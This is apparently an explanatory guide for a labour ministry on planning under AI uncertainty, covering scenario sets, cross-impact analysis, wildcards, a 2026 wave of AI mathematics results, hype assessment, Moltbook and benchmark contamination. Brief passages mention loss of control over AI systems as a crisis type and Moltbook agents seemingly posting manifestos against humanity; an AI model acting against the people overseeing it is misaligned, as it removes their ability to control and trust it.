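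Unlike the UK set, the OECD set includes a scenario in which AI plateaus at roughly its 2025 capabilities, but the scenario's numbers are already obsolete. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that time horizons would double once more and then stop. That gave AI systems a horizon of about four hours on software tasks in mid-2030, whereas METR had measured 27 hours by November 2026. A planner can still use the scenario after moving the plateau to a higher level and a later date.

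*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a third set of scenarios. Its five scenarios range from a new "AI winter", in which investment collapses, to an explosion in machine intelligence. CFG presents them on two axes: whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, AI becomes cheap and useful and people have time to adapt. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads through freely available models and sets off a wave of automated hacking.

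These two axes only organise the finished set. CFG says its team began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether 20 or more countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, sorted the remaining combinations into about ten types, and developed its scenarios from those.

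CFG explains some of its rejections, so outsiders can check them. It ruled out scenarios with an AI arms race between the United States and China in which AI does not accelerate research, because governments would probably not treat the technology as urgent enough. This rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. CFG also left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse because it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely.

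CFG also assumed that, without an international agreement, the world could not have both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China. It defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as an American developer being less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Rejecting this combination is harder to defend, because both conditions would hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else. The rule therefore excludes a scenario that China's competitors would want to plan for.

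CFG also dropped job losses and rapid uptake from its core questions because it regarded both as consequences of other factors, such as how capable or autonomous AI becomes. The economic sceptics dispute that view. The ministry would have to put adoption back into the CFG scenarios before using them.

### Scoring how uncertainties influence one another

Ruling out incompatible pairs of outcomes works badly when several forces act on the same outcome. Cross-impact analysis handles this by having experts rate how strongly each outcome promotes or discourages every other one. In a common version, cross-impact balance, they might score each influence from −3 to +3. For each factor in a combination, analysts then add up the influences on its possible outcomes and check whether the combination contains the one favoured most.

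The UK's Take-Off scenario shows the difference. It combines very low security with high adoption, a pair that experts might reject because firms avoid systems they cannot trust. Suppose low security contributes −3 to high adoption and high capability contributes +2. The total is −1, so high adoption looks inconsistent. But in Take-Off, an arms race also drives adoption. If the race contributes +2, the total becomes +1 and high adoption is consistent. These scores are made up, but the UK narrative explains the high adoption in a similar way. A combination is consistent only if every outcome in it passes this test.

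The method requires many more judgements, because experts must score each influence in both directions and decide how strong it is. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) tries to reduce this work by replacing the panel with AI. In its example, on Germany's energy transition to 2050, five simulated experts from different fields debate the factors, fill in the full table of influences and agree on a starting scenario. This could help a small organisation that cannot assemble a real panel. But a single AI model can play all five experts, and their agreement is then weak evidence that anyone else would agree. The proposal also allows a different model for each expert, which would help if the models did not all overlook the same things.

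### Generating sets by computer

Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact analysis both produce an end state, but someone still has to work out the events that lead to it. Their program, Polyscene, generates those events as well.

The analyst first describes the starting situation and the events that could change it. Each event has preconditions and effects. In one story from a simplified version of Shell's oil exercise, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and a united cartel of oil producers imposes an embargo. One rule is that an embargo can continue only while the cartel remains united. In a second story, the cartel splits, the region stays at peace and the economy grows.

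The analyst also sets a budget, which in practice is the maximum number of events. Polyscene then searches for every distinct outcome it can reach within that budget through a story that passes the tests for plausibility, consistency, relevance and challenge. It returns one scenario for each outcome and does not rank the scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage in the search.

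The researchers tested Polyscene on wars among six countries, starting from the relationships between them on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes. With a budget of five events, Polyscene reached eight of these outcomes. Five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one scenario, and those five covered all three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026. If each war involved one pair, a random choice of five pairs would include all three only about 2% of the time.

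Random choice is easy to beat, since anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have picked out the hostile pairs. The researchers also published the test in October 2026, after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their rules. A second test, on shipping, was less successful. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea starting in December 2023, but they missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

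For AI, the difficult part would be writing the rules. Someone would have to specify what must happen before a firm can replace its payroll clerks, or how much faster research becomes once AI does most of it. Experts disagree on these questions. An analyst would do better to run the program once with each camp's rules and compare the two sets of scenarios than to ask the camps to agree on one set of rules.

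### Where bias enters

Every method described so far depends on someone's sense of what could happen. The B-36 designers would have struggled to keep atomic bombs and jet fighters in a set of scenarios if colleagues could strike out whatever seemed far-fetched. The Government Office for Science called a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen, so its scenarios were limited by what those experts could imagine. It partly compensated by listing more radical "wildcards" separately. CFG concedes that judgements of plausibility depend on who makes them, so it challenged its own assumptions in structured discussions and asked outside experts to suggest futures it had missed.

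Publishing the rejected pairs, with reasons, would be a stronger safeguard. Readers could then restore an excluded scenario by disputing one rejection, as they can with CFG's rule about the front-runner.

Voting may further reduce the set's diversity. Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that workshop participants tend to favour familiar futures and the first assumption they hear, and that the evidence on whether scenario planning corrects such biases is mixed. They do not discuss voting, and the UK office asked its experts for diverse and interesting scenarios, which should favour some unfamiliar ones. A more basic problem is that people vote for scenarios one at a time, so the five most popular can still resemble one another. A team could avoid this by letting experts choose the first scenario and then repeatedly adding whichever remaining scenario differs most from those already chosen.

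The UK office deliberately left any new action by the UK government out of its scenarios, explaining that officials cannot test a policy against a scenario that already contains it. In 2023 it also excluded largely benign futures, so all five scenarios were difficult. Most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would require intervention. The office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

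That reasoning is sound as long as readers remember it. The recession-level unemployment in Transformation Economy is what might happen if the government did not respond, so the ministry should not quote it as a forecast. The 2026 revision added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities. This scenario relies heavily on allied countries agreeing on safety standards after a series of dangerous incidents, so the set allows other governments' policies to go unusually well even though it leaves out British policy.

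A list that experts pick by hand, without declared axes, can be skewed much more. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism. Planners derived a list of needed capabilities from the 15 scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this list neglected other threats as a result.

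Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing the axes in advance and finding a scenario for every combination. Their collection covers four kinds of AI crisis, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Each kind has three two-ended axes, including whether the harm is intended, so it needs eight scenarios. This prevents a team from filling a list with versions of the same fear, but it does not remove all bias. When several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the more severe. They compared their collection with the UK's five futures and found that most of it fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They accept that some bias may be unavoidable and prefer to make it visible.

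Planners cannot rely on consulting several sets to cancel out such biases, because the published ones are not independent. The UK office cites the OECD paper and lists the paper's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, among its advisers. Both sets rely partly on METR's time horizons. If both describe AI systems completing month-long tasks by 2030, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

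Organisations that use a published set may also select from it. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two in which progress slows. It reasoned that advanced AI was coming anyway and that the open question was how the health system would use it. After the progress of 2026, that is a defensible assumption about capability. But all three remaining scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption. If the labour ministry made the same choice, it could not use the scenarios to test whether its retraining scheme would waste money if employers were slow to adopt AI.

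## Wildcards: surprises with large effects

Scenario builders discard futures that their experts find implausible, but some of those futures happen anyway. They can list a few as wildcards so that planners still consider them. The UK office kept such a list alongside its scenarios, and the labour ministry needs its own list of surprises that could disrupt its plan.

### The 1992 definition and Petersen's version

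In 1992, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future defined a wildcard as a development or event with "a relatively low probability of occurrence but a likely high impact". The definition sets no threshold for probability or impact.

The futurist John Petersen popularized the idea with his book *Out of the Blue*. *Wild Cards* (2001), an essay based on the book, uses a much stricter definition than the one from 1992. For Petersen, a wildcard is global, directly affects people's lives and can disrupt them for better or worse. No single institution can control it, and it moves too fast for society to respond. The large numbers of women who took paid jobs in the 1950s surprised people and changed families and economies, but Petersen doesn't count this as a wildcard because institutions had time to adjust. He also excludes world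 wars, since at least the aggressor sees them coming. He thought the last real wildcard was probably the crash of 1929 and the depression that followed.

Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, points out that many published examples of wildcards do not meet the usual definition. She separates wildcards from gradual changes, which can surprise people just as much if nobody was tracking them.

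Petersen's conditions are too narrow for the ministry. A software failure that stopped wage payments in one country would not be global, but it would severely disrupt the ministry's work for the year. The 1992 definition works better if the ministry measures "high impact" by the damage to its own plan.

### What a wildcard is not

Futurists have many names for surprises. *Using the future* (Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, 2025) has a chapter called "The animal kingdom of unexpected events". *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), an article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, treats wildcards, black swans and "long tail" events as the same thing, but it helps to separate them because these events call for different preparations.

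A known tail risk is rare, but experts can estimate its frequency from past cases. An insurer, for instance, can use a river town's flood records to price flood insurance. One of The Strategist's examples, a solar flare that destroys satellite communications, is close to this kind of risk because scientists have records of solar storms. Another, fusion power that provides almost limitless clean energy, has no past cases to count.

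Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan* (2007) defines a black swan as an event with an extreme effect that nothing in people's experience led them to expect, but which they afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. The name refers to Europeans' belief that all swans were white, which they held until they reached Australia. Planners can write down a wildcard and prepare for it, but they cannot list their own black swans, because listing an event means they have already thought of it.

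Weak signals are early, incomplete evidence that an event may be coming, such as one payroll firm in one city that quietly stops hiring. *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) proposes a system for managing wildcards that begins by looking for weak signals.

The extreme end of a familiar trend is not a wildcard either. If clerical employment has been falling by 2% a year and then falls by 5%, the ministry has had bad luck, but within a range its forecasters could have given it. A law banning AI from payroll offices would be a wildcard because it would break the trend.

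All these distinctions have the same weakness, because whether an event is improbable depends on who is judging it, when, and with what information. People living in Australia, for example, had always known about black swans. A useful entry on the ministry's list would therefore replace "unlikely" with "the ministry's forecasters gave this 3% in December 2026", which someone can check later.

### Were the mathematics results of 2026 wildcards?

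The year 2026 is an unusually good test because many mathematicians and forecasters had put their expectations in writing. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

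A forecaster who relied on base rates could not have predicted this. Even at the record pace of four a year, the expected number for six months is two. If problems were solved independently at that pace, the probability of 32 or more would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Since it happened anyway, it is sensible to conclude that the model was wrong. Its base rate came from a time when human mathematicians worked without AI.

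Most of the surprise came on the night of 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard.

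Three weeks later, an OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis held that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than *n*, so for any such *c*, the algorithm needs fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once *n* is large enough.

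Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had followed the Unique Games Conjecture for 20 years. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking of another 10 to 20 years, "not 7 months" (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). The wildcard for him was the date of the proof, since he had always expected one.

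The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a different case, because some experts had doubted it for years. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published his estimates for the major open questions, which Seto reprints in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Williams gave the hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and a stronger version only 25%, though he called the numbers "nothing too rigorous" in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange. He also gave a 20% chance to P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow called that figure "nearly 20% too high" in Computational Complexity (2018). A proof that P = NP would therefore be a wildcard for Fortnow but only a moderate surprise for Williams.

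But Williams's estimates have no dates, so they are not forecasts in the sense used here. Someone can think a hypothesis 30% likely to be false and still give only a 1% chance that anyone will refute it next year. Fortnow made roughly this distinction in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them "in the near future". The refutation came ten years later, so it isn't clear that he was wrong.

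In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2030 figure at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) required the AI to work independently and also required a peer-reviewed paper. In mid-2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

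By early November 2026 there was a computer-generated formal proof for the prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's low figure for 2027 may still prove right, because a problem counts as solved in the forecasting question only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A forecaster who gave 2027 almost no chance because of that rule will score well, even though the solutions came in 2026. A planner who used the 10% as a measure of how soon AI could do such mathematics would have misread it.

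Some of the experts' reasons have held up less well than their numbers. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all", and others doubted that present methods could ever supply the new ideas. One of the October results bears directly on these doubts. It concerns the long-standing question of how many colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five using a network of 1,581 points, and OpenAI's model raised it to six. The model adapted an older idea about colourings in a new way. This was entirely different from the approach Gasarch (2026) first assumed in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, which was a clever search for a bigger network.

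There is a good case that all this was a steep trend. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that AI systems struggled with simple school word problems five years earlier. By mid-2025, two companies' systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Algorithmic Bridge lists AI results from late July 2026 that overturned conjectures 30 and 153 years old. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each, but that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. Anyone scanning for weak signals should have wanted that number most. At $2,000 a problem, the obvious next step was to try thousands, and OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempts.

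A steady trend in ability can also produce a sudden jump in results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that famous open problems require a skill level between 91 and 100, and that AI starts at 50 and gains ten points a year. It solves none of them for four years and all of them in the fifth. The timing of the announcement about the Unique Games Conjecture made the jump look even sharper. The manuscript was dated 23 September, so people inside OpenAI had nearly two weeks to get used to it before the announcement. On 22 September, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) had written in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where the field would be in two years, "or even three months".

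Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after the release. For the mathematician Xiaolei Wu, whose field lost almost all its major open problems overnight, the release continued a trend but came about a year earlier than expected. It was a wildcard for another mathematician, Tim Santens, who had regarded one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction".

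Whether an effect is large, the other half of the definition, also depends on who is asking. The results upended the work of mathematicians, and several of them feared for young people entering the field. The practical effects were small. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm for 3-SAT will never beat the methods engineers already use, and Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the partial Riemann result as "none". The results did not change anyone's wages in November. For the labour ministry, the mathematics was an indicator rather than a wildcard. It is strong evidence that present methods can produce new ideas, but much weaker evidence about work that depends on judgement.

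One lesson does carry over to payroll offices. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why people believed certain problems had no faster algorithms. The first reason each time was that many people had looked for one and failed. He admitted that this was not mathematical evidence. It was still a reasonable guide while only people were looking. The argument that a payroll office can't be automated because no firm has managed it relies on the same kind of reasoning.

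### Testing a plan with wildcards

Planners can test the ministry's plan by adding each wildcard to every scenario in the set and checking which parts of the plan fail. The table shows this test for five hypothetical events in two of the ministry's scenarios.

| Wildcard | If employers adopt AI slowly | If employers adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A war halts the supply of advanced chips | Little changes, because payroll offices still have their clerks | AI services become scarce and expensive, and firms want back clerks who have retrained for other work |
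| AI stops improving in 2027 | The retraining scheme may turn out to be unnecessary | Firms keep replacing clerks with the tools they have, so closing the scheme would be a mistake |
| Parliament bans AI from payroll work | Nothing breaks | Employers have to rehire thousands of clerks by a legal deadline |
| A faulty AI update leaves two million workers unpaid | Few offices use the system, and staff correct the error by hand | The ministry needs emergency payments that it has not budgeted for |
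| A free AI system appears that can install itself in any office | Vacancies collapse within one quarter | The retraining scheme is far too small |

Wildcards can speed change up as well as slow it down, and the last row shows a fault in the ministry's trigger, which requires clerical vacancies to fall for three consecutive quarters. If vacancies fell to almost nothing in one quarter and stayed there, the trigger might never go off, even though the ministry would need it most then. A second trigger for a very large fall in a single quarter would be easy to add and would fix this.

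Whether a plateau counts as a wildcard also depends on what the planner expects. The OECD and CFG sets already include a scenario in which progress stalls, so a plateau would be an ordinary test for planners using them. It would be a wildcard for a planner using the UK's 2026 set, where even the slowest scenario has AI substantially better than today's.

Planners first have to choose the events, by scanning specialists, news and weak signals for candidates and then ranking them to decide which deserve a meeting. It makes more sense to rank events by how badly they would damage the plan and how little warning they would give than by probability multiplied by impact, as many planners would, because the probabilities are the least reliable part. The futurist Marcus Barber suggested a related approach in 2004, in which planners first identify a system's weak points and then ask what kinds of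 event would hit them. For the ministry, one weak point is that nobody may remember how to run a payroll by hand. A chip shortage, a ban and a faulty update would all expose it, and keeping a reserve of trained clerks would help with all three.

Planners can also run a pre-mortem, in which they assume that the plan or forecast has already gone wrong and explain how it happened. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes doing this for the Millennium Prize question. He reasoned that if he turned out to be wrong, he had either overestimated how hard such problems are for machines or believed too much of the hype, and he thought the first more likely. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median, and events have so far gone in the direction he suspected. However, the biggest influence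 on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away.

The list will miss things however long it grows, as Kahn and Mann's list of attacks did. So planners reserve some probability for events nobody listed, and keep some money and staff uncommitted to any particular event.

### Why rare events matter together

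If the ministry lists 20 wildcards and gives each a 3% chance of happening by the end of 2030, each one looks safe to ignore on its own. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.97^20, or 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of at least one. Kahn and Mann's remark about the absence of improbable events was somewhat exaggerated for a list of this size, since a period without a wildcard is still slightly more likely than not. But a plan that works only if nothing on the list happens has only about an even chance of working.

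Wildcards are rarely independent. Petersen observed that one can set off others. In Petersen's example, an environmental disaster starts an epidemic, which leads to quarantines and then to the collapse of the airlines. Several wildcards can also share a cause. For example, a military crisis between the United States and China could halt chip supplies, provoke cyberattacks and lead governments to seize control of AI companies.

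To see what a shared cause does, suppose there is a 10% chance of such a crisis. Each of the 20 events has a 21% chance if the crisis happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of each event is still 3% (0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1%).

| Number of wildcards by 2030 | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| One or two | 44% | 18% |
| Three or more | 2% | 8% |

This kind of correlation makes a quiet period more likely, but it also makes a very bad one about four times as likely. The chance of at least one wildcard drops from 46% to 26%, but in a crisis the ministry should expect about four of the 20 events at once. Petersen warned that even unrelated shocks do more damage when they arrive close together, because the first has already used up the capacity to respond. A reserve big enough for only one emergency would therefore be too small in such a crisis.

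Some events exclude each other, which raises the chance that at least one will happen. For example, AI cannot both stop improving for good in 2027 and surpass every expert in 2029. The chance of at least one event would be 60% if all 20 were mutually exclusive and 3% if they always occurred together. Without knowing how the events are connected, the ministry can say only that the chance lies between those limits.

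The mathematics results were strongly correlated. A forecaster in January 2026 might have treated the Unique Games Conjecture, the colouring of the plane and the partial Riemann result as separate long shots, and multiplied their small probabilities to get a joint probability near zero. All three came on the same night because a single improvement in AI had made them possible. A single improvement could also affect payroll clerks, bookkeepers and insurance assessors together, so the ministry shouldn't assume that when one of these occupations shrinks, the others will absorb its workers.

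### Objections

Planners can always add another event to a list of wildcards. Under Barber's approach, they have little reason to do so once new events stop exposing new weak points. This stopping rule is imperfect, since planners may not recognise all the weak points.

Planners also overlook dull events in favour of vivid ones. The Strategist's list of plausible shocks consists entirely of vivid events: solar flares, fusion power, quantum computers that break encryption, an accident in synthetic biology and a chain of collisions between satellites. The American emergency planners who wrote mostly about terrorism had a similar problem. A duller event may upset the labour ministry, such as a court ruling that makes employers liable for every mistake an AI system makes in a payslip, or an insurer's decision to stop covering such mistakes. Payroll managers are more likely than futurists to suggest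 these events, so the ministry should ask them to supply part of the list.

The most serious objection, that nobody can estimate the probabilities, is largely correct. If each independent event had a 1% chance instead of 3%, the chance of at least one of the 20 would be 18% instead of 46%. At 6% it would be 71%. No expert can reliably tell a 1% event from a 6% one when neither has ever happened. The 46% is therefore no use as a forecast, and a ministry would be wrong to put it in a budget document. The calculation does support the weaker conclusion that a plan should not depend on the absence of surprises, which holds across most of this range. The case for repairing the ministry's trigger and its reserve of clerks does not depend on the probabilities. The Strategist suggests a similar test, asking which precautions the organisation would regret not having taken and favouring those that make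 sense across many wildcards.

It is harder to say whether the exercises improve preparedness. Mendonca and colleagues propose rather than test a system for managing wildcards. Petersen and The Strategist recommend thinking about wildcards without comparing organisations that did so with organisations that did not. The Strategist acknowledges that defence reviews before 2022 failed to provide enough resources for the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although scenario planners had surely considered a land war in Europe. It adds that "it isn't the scenario's fault" if decision-makers do nothing. That is fair to the people who wrote the scenarios, but no result could count against the method if good preparation is credited to the exercise and poor preparation is always blamed on managers who didn't listen.

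The ministry could run a better test itself by giving the exercise to a random half of its regional offices and holding ordinary planning meetings in the rest. Waiting for a real wildcard would take too long, but within a year the ministry could compare how many offices in each group had changed a budget, a contract or a trigger. It could then test all the offices with a simulated shock that was not on anyone's list.

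## Telling hype from real advances

A company announces that its AI system can run a payroll without human help, and a columnist replies that the whole industry is a fraud. A labour ministry has to decide how much either statement should change its plan. Calling a claim hype means only that it goes beyond the evidence, and the technology may still matter.

Neither excitement nor neglect is a good guide to whether a technology will matter. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001 because investors had paid far too much for them, but online shopping still went on to change retail. Neural networks attracted little money for much of the 1990s and 2000s, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend on them.

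A claim can come true and still have been hype. Sarma and colleagues note that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. If the company proves right, it will deserve credit as a forecaster, but that won't show that the public evidence at the time justified such a precise date.

### The hype cycle and the investment bubble

The best-known model of hype is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that its analysts Jackie Fenn and Mark Raskino set out in *Mastering the Hype Cycle* (2008). CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* lists five phases: the innovation trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. If an AI payroll system followed this curve, a demonstration would excite employers and many would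 buy the system, but wrong payslips would then put them off. Over the following years, they would learn which parts of payroll it does well.

Gartner tells clients that its hype cycle shows how a technology "will evolve over time". The writer David Gerard objects that nobody derived the curve from empirical studies. He traces the idea to a short magazine article by a writer named Fosdick, who admits that he never quantified the observation. Gerard adds that people promoting failed technologies like the curve because it makes recovery look inevitable.

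Later checks mostly support him. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts from 2000 onward, covering more than 200 technologies, and found that only a handful had roughly followed the curve. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. A ministry therefore cannot assume that employers who lose interest in AI payroll systems will regain it, or that a slump will follow a burst of excitement.

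*Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), by the economist Carlota Perez, explains why bubbles form around technologies that matter. It describes five revolutions since the 1770s, including railways, electricity and computing. During the "installation" period of each, financiers fund more of the new technology than anyone can yet use and drive up asset prices until they crash. In the "deployment" period that follows, the rest of the economy learns to use what was built. Many investors in British railways lost their savings in the 1840s, for example, but the track they had funded remained available.

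Five cases are too few to establish a law, and historians can argue about where each period begins. Her account is still a useful warning against treating a market crash as evidence that the technology has stalled. If AI shares crashed in 2027, that would show that investors had paid too much, but AI systems could keep improving and employers could keep buying them. The crash alone would therefore be a poor reason for the ministry to close its retraining scheme.

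### A test for announcements

A forecaster can judge an announcement by estimating how likely the company would be to make it if the capability were real, and how likely if the capability were not. Only the ratio of these two probabilities should change the forecast. Even an impressive announcement is almost no evidence if the company would have made it either way.

Suppose the ministry's forecaster gives a 20% chance that any AI system can run the payroll of a 500-person firm for a month without help. A software company then announces that its product can. The forecaster thinks the chance of such an announcement was 90% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, because the company could have relied on a rehearsed demonstration. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5.

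The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, which is a 27% chance. The announcement therefore raises the forecast by seven percentage points, and 50 newspaper articles that only repeat the announcement should not raise the forecast any further.

Next, the forecaster considers an audited trial on real payrolls. A successful trial has a 70% chance of appearing within a year if the system works and a 7% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 10 to 1. It would raise the odds to 15 to 4, or 79%. If the year passes without one, that is evidence against the system, because a working product would probably have produced something to publish. The ratio is then 30 to 93, and the forecast falls to 11%, lower than before the announcement.

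The same questions apply to critics. If a columnist would call the product hype 95% of the time when it didn't work and 85% of the time when it did, a column calling it hype should lower the original 20% only to 18%.

These inputs are all guesses, and the forecast depends heavily on them. If the company would have made a false announcement only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and the forecast would rise to 43%. The ministry can improve on these guesses by listing the company's past announcements and checking how many proved true. It also has to write down exactly which capability is in question, because an announcement that strongly supports one claim may provide no evidence for a more ambitious one.

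### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, shared a post from the site that turned out to be written by a person posing as a bot, according to Business Today's (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

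A reader could have discounted the viral posts before anyone traced them. People had good reason to write such posts themselves, and the site did little to stop them. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found exposed credentials that let an outsider pose as any agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, a figure that *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) repeats. A startling post was therefore about equally likely whether or not agents were acting on their own, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

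*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to get better evidence of whether agents were acting on their own. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. For example, gaps that average four hours with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours give 0.3. Li treated anything below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and anything above 1 as a sign of human influence.

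Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li traced six viral phenomena to their origins and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with irregular accounts, one came from the site's design, and one was mixed.

Irregular timing does not prove that a person dictated a post. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than among all agents. This shows that irregular agents had attentive owners, which fits Li's interpretation, but it doesn't show what those owners told the agents to write. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owners' accounts, had no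 significant association with timing.

The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 concluded that "Everything about Moltbook is hype." That describes the stories about machine consciousness well but is too sweeping for the rest. Li points out that tens of thousands of agents did read and reply to one another's posts, on a larger scale than in any earlier experiment. The exchanges were shallow, and nearly 94% of comments were direct replies to a post with no further conversation.

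Meta and OpenAI did not treat Moltbook as a hoax either. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta bought it in March and that OpenAI had already hired the creator of the underlying agent software. These deals are weak evidence, because large companies sometimes buy things because they fear a rival will. The important claim for the ministry was always the modest one that ordinary people could give software agents access to their accounts and leave them to act. Moltbook supported that claim, and its exposed credentials were a warning to any employer thinking of giving such an agent access to bank details.

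### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Sarma and colleagues document several ways in which benchmark scores lose value as evidence, even though they look more objective than viral posts.

One problem is saturation, when the best systems all score near the maximum. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have clustered in the high 80s, close to the 90% or so that human experts score. A new model would now score in that range whether it was slightly better than its predecessor or far better, so the ministry could not use the score to tell how much it had improved.

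Test questions can also leak into the training data, a problem called contamination. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which would be difficult for a system that had never seen the questions. Developers can also tune a system for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for developing the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

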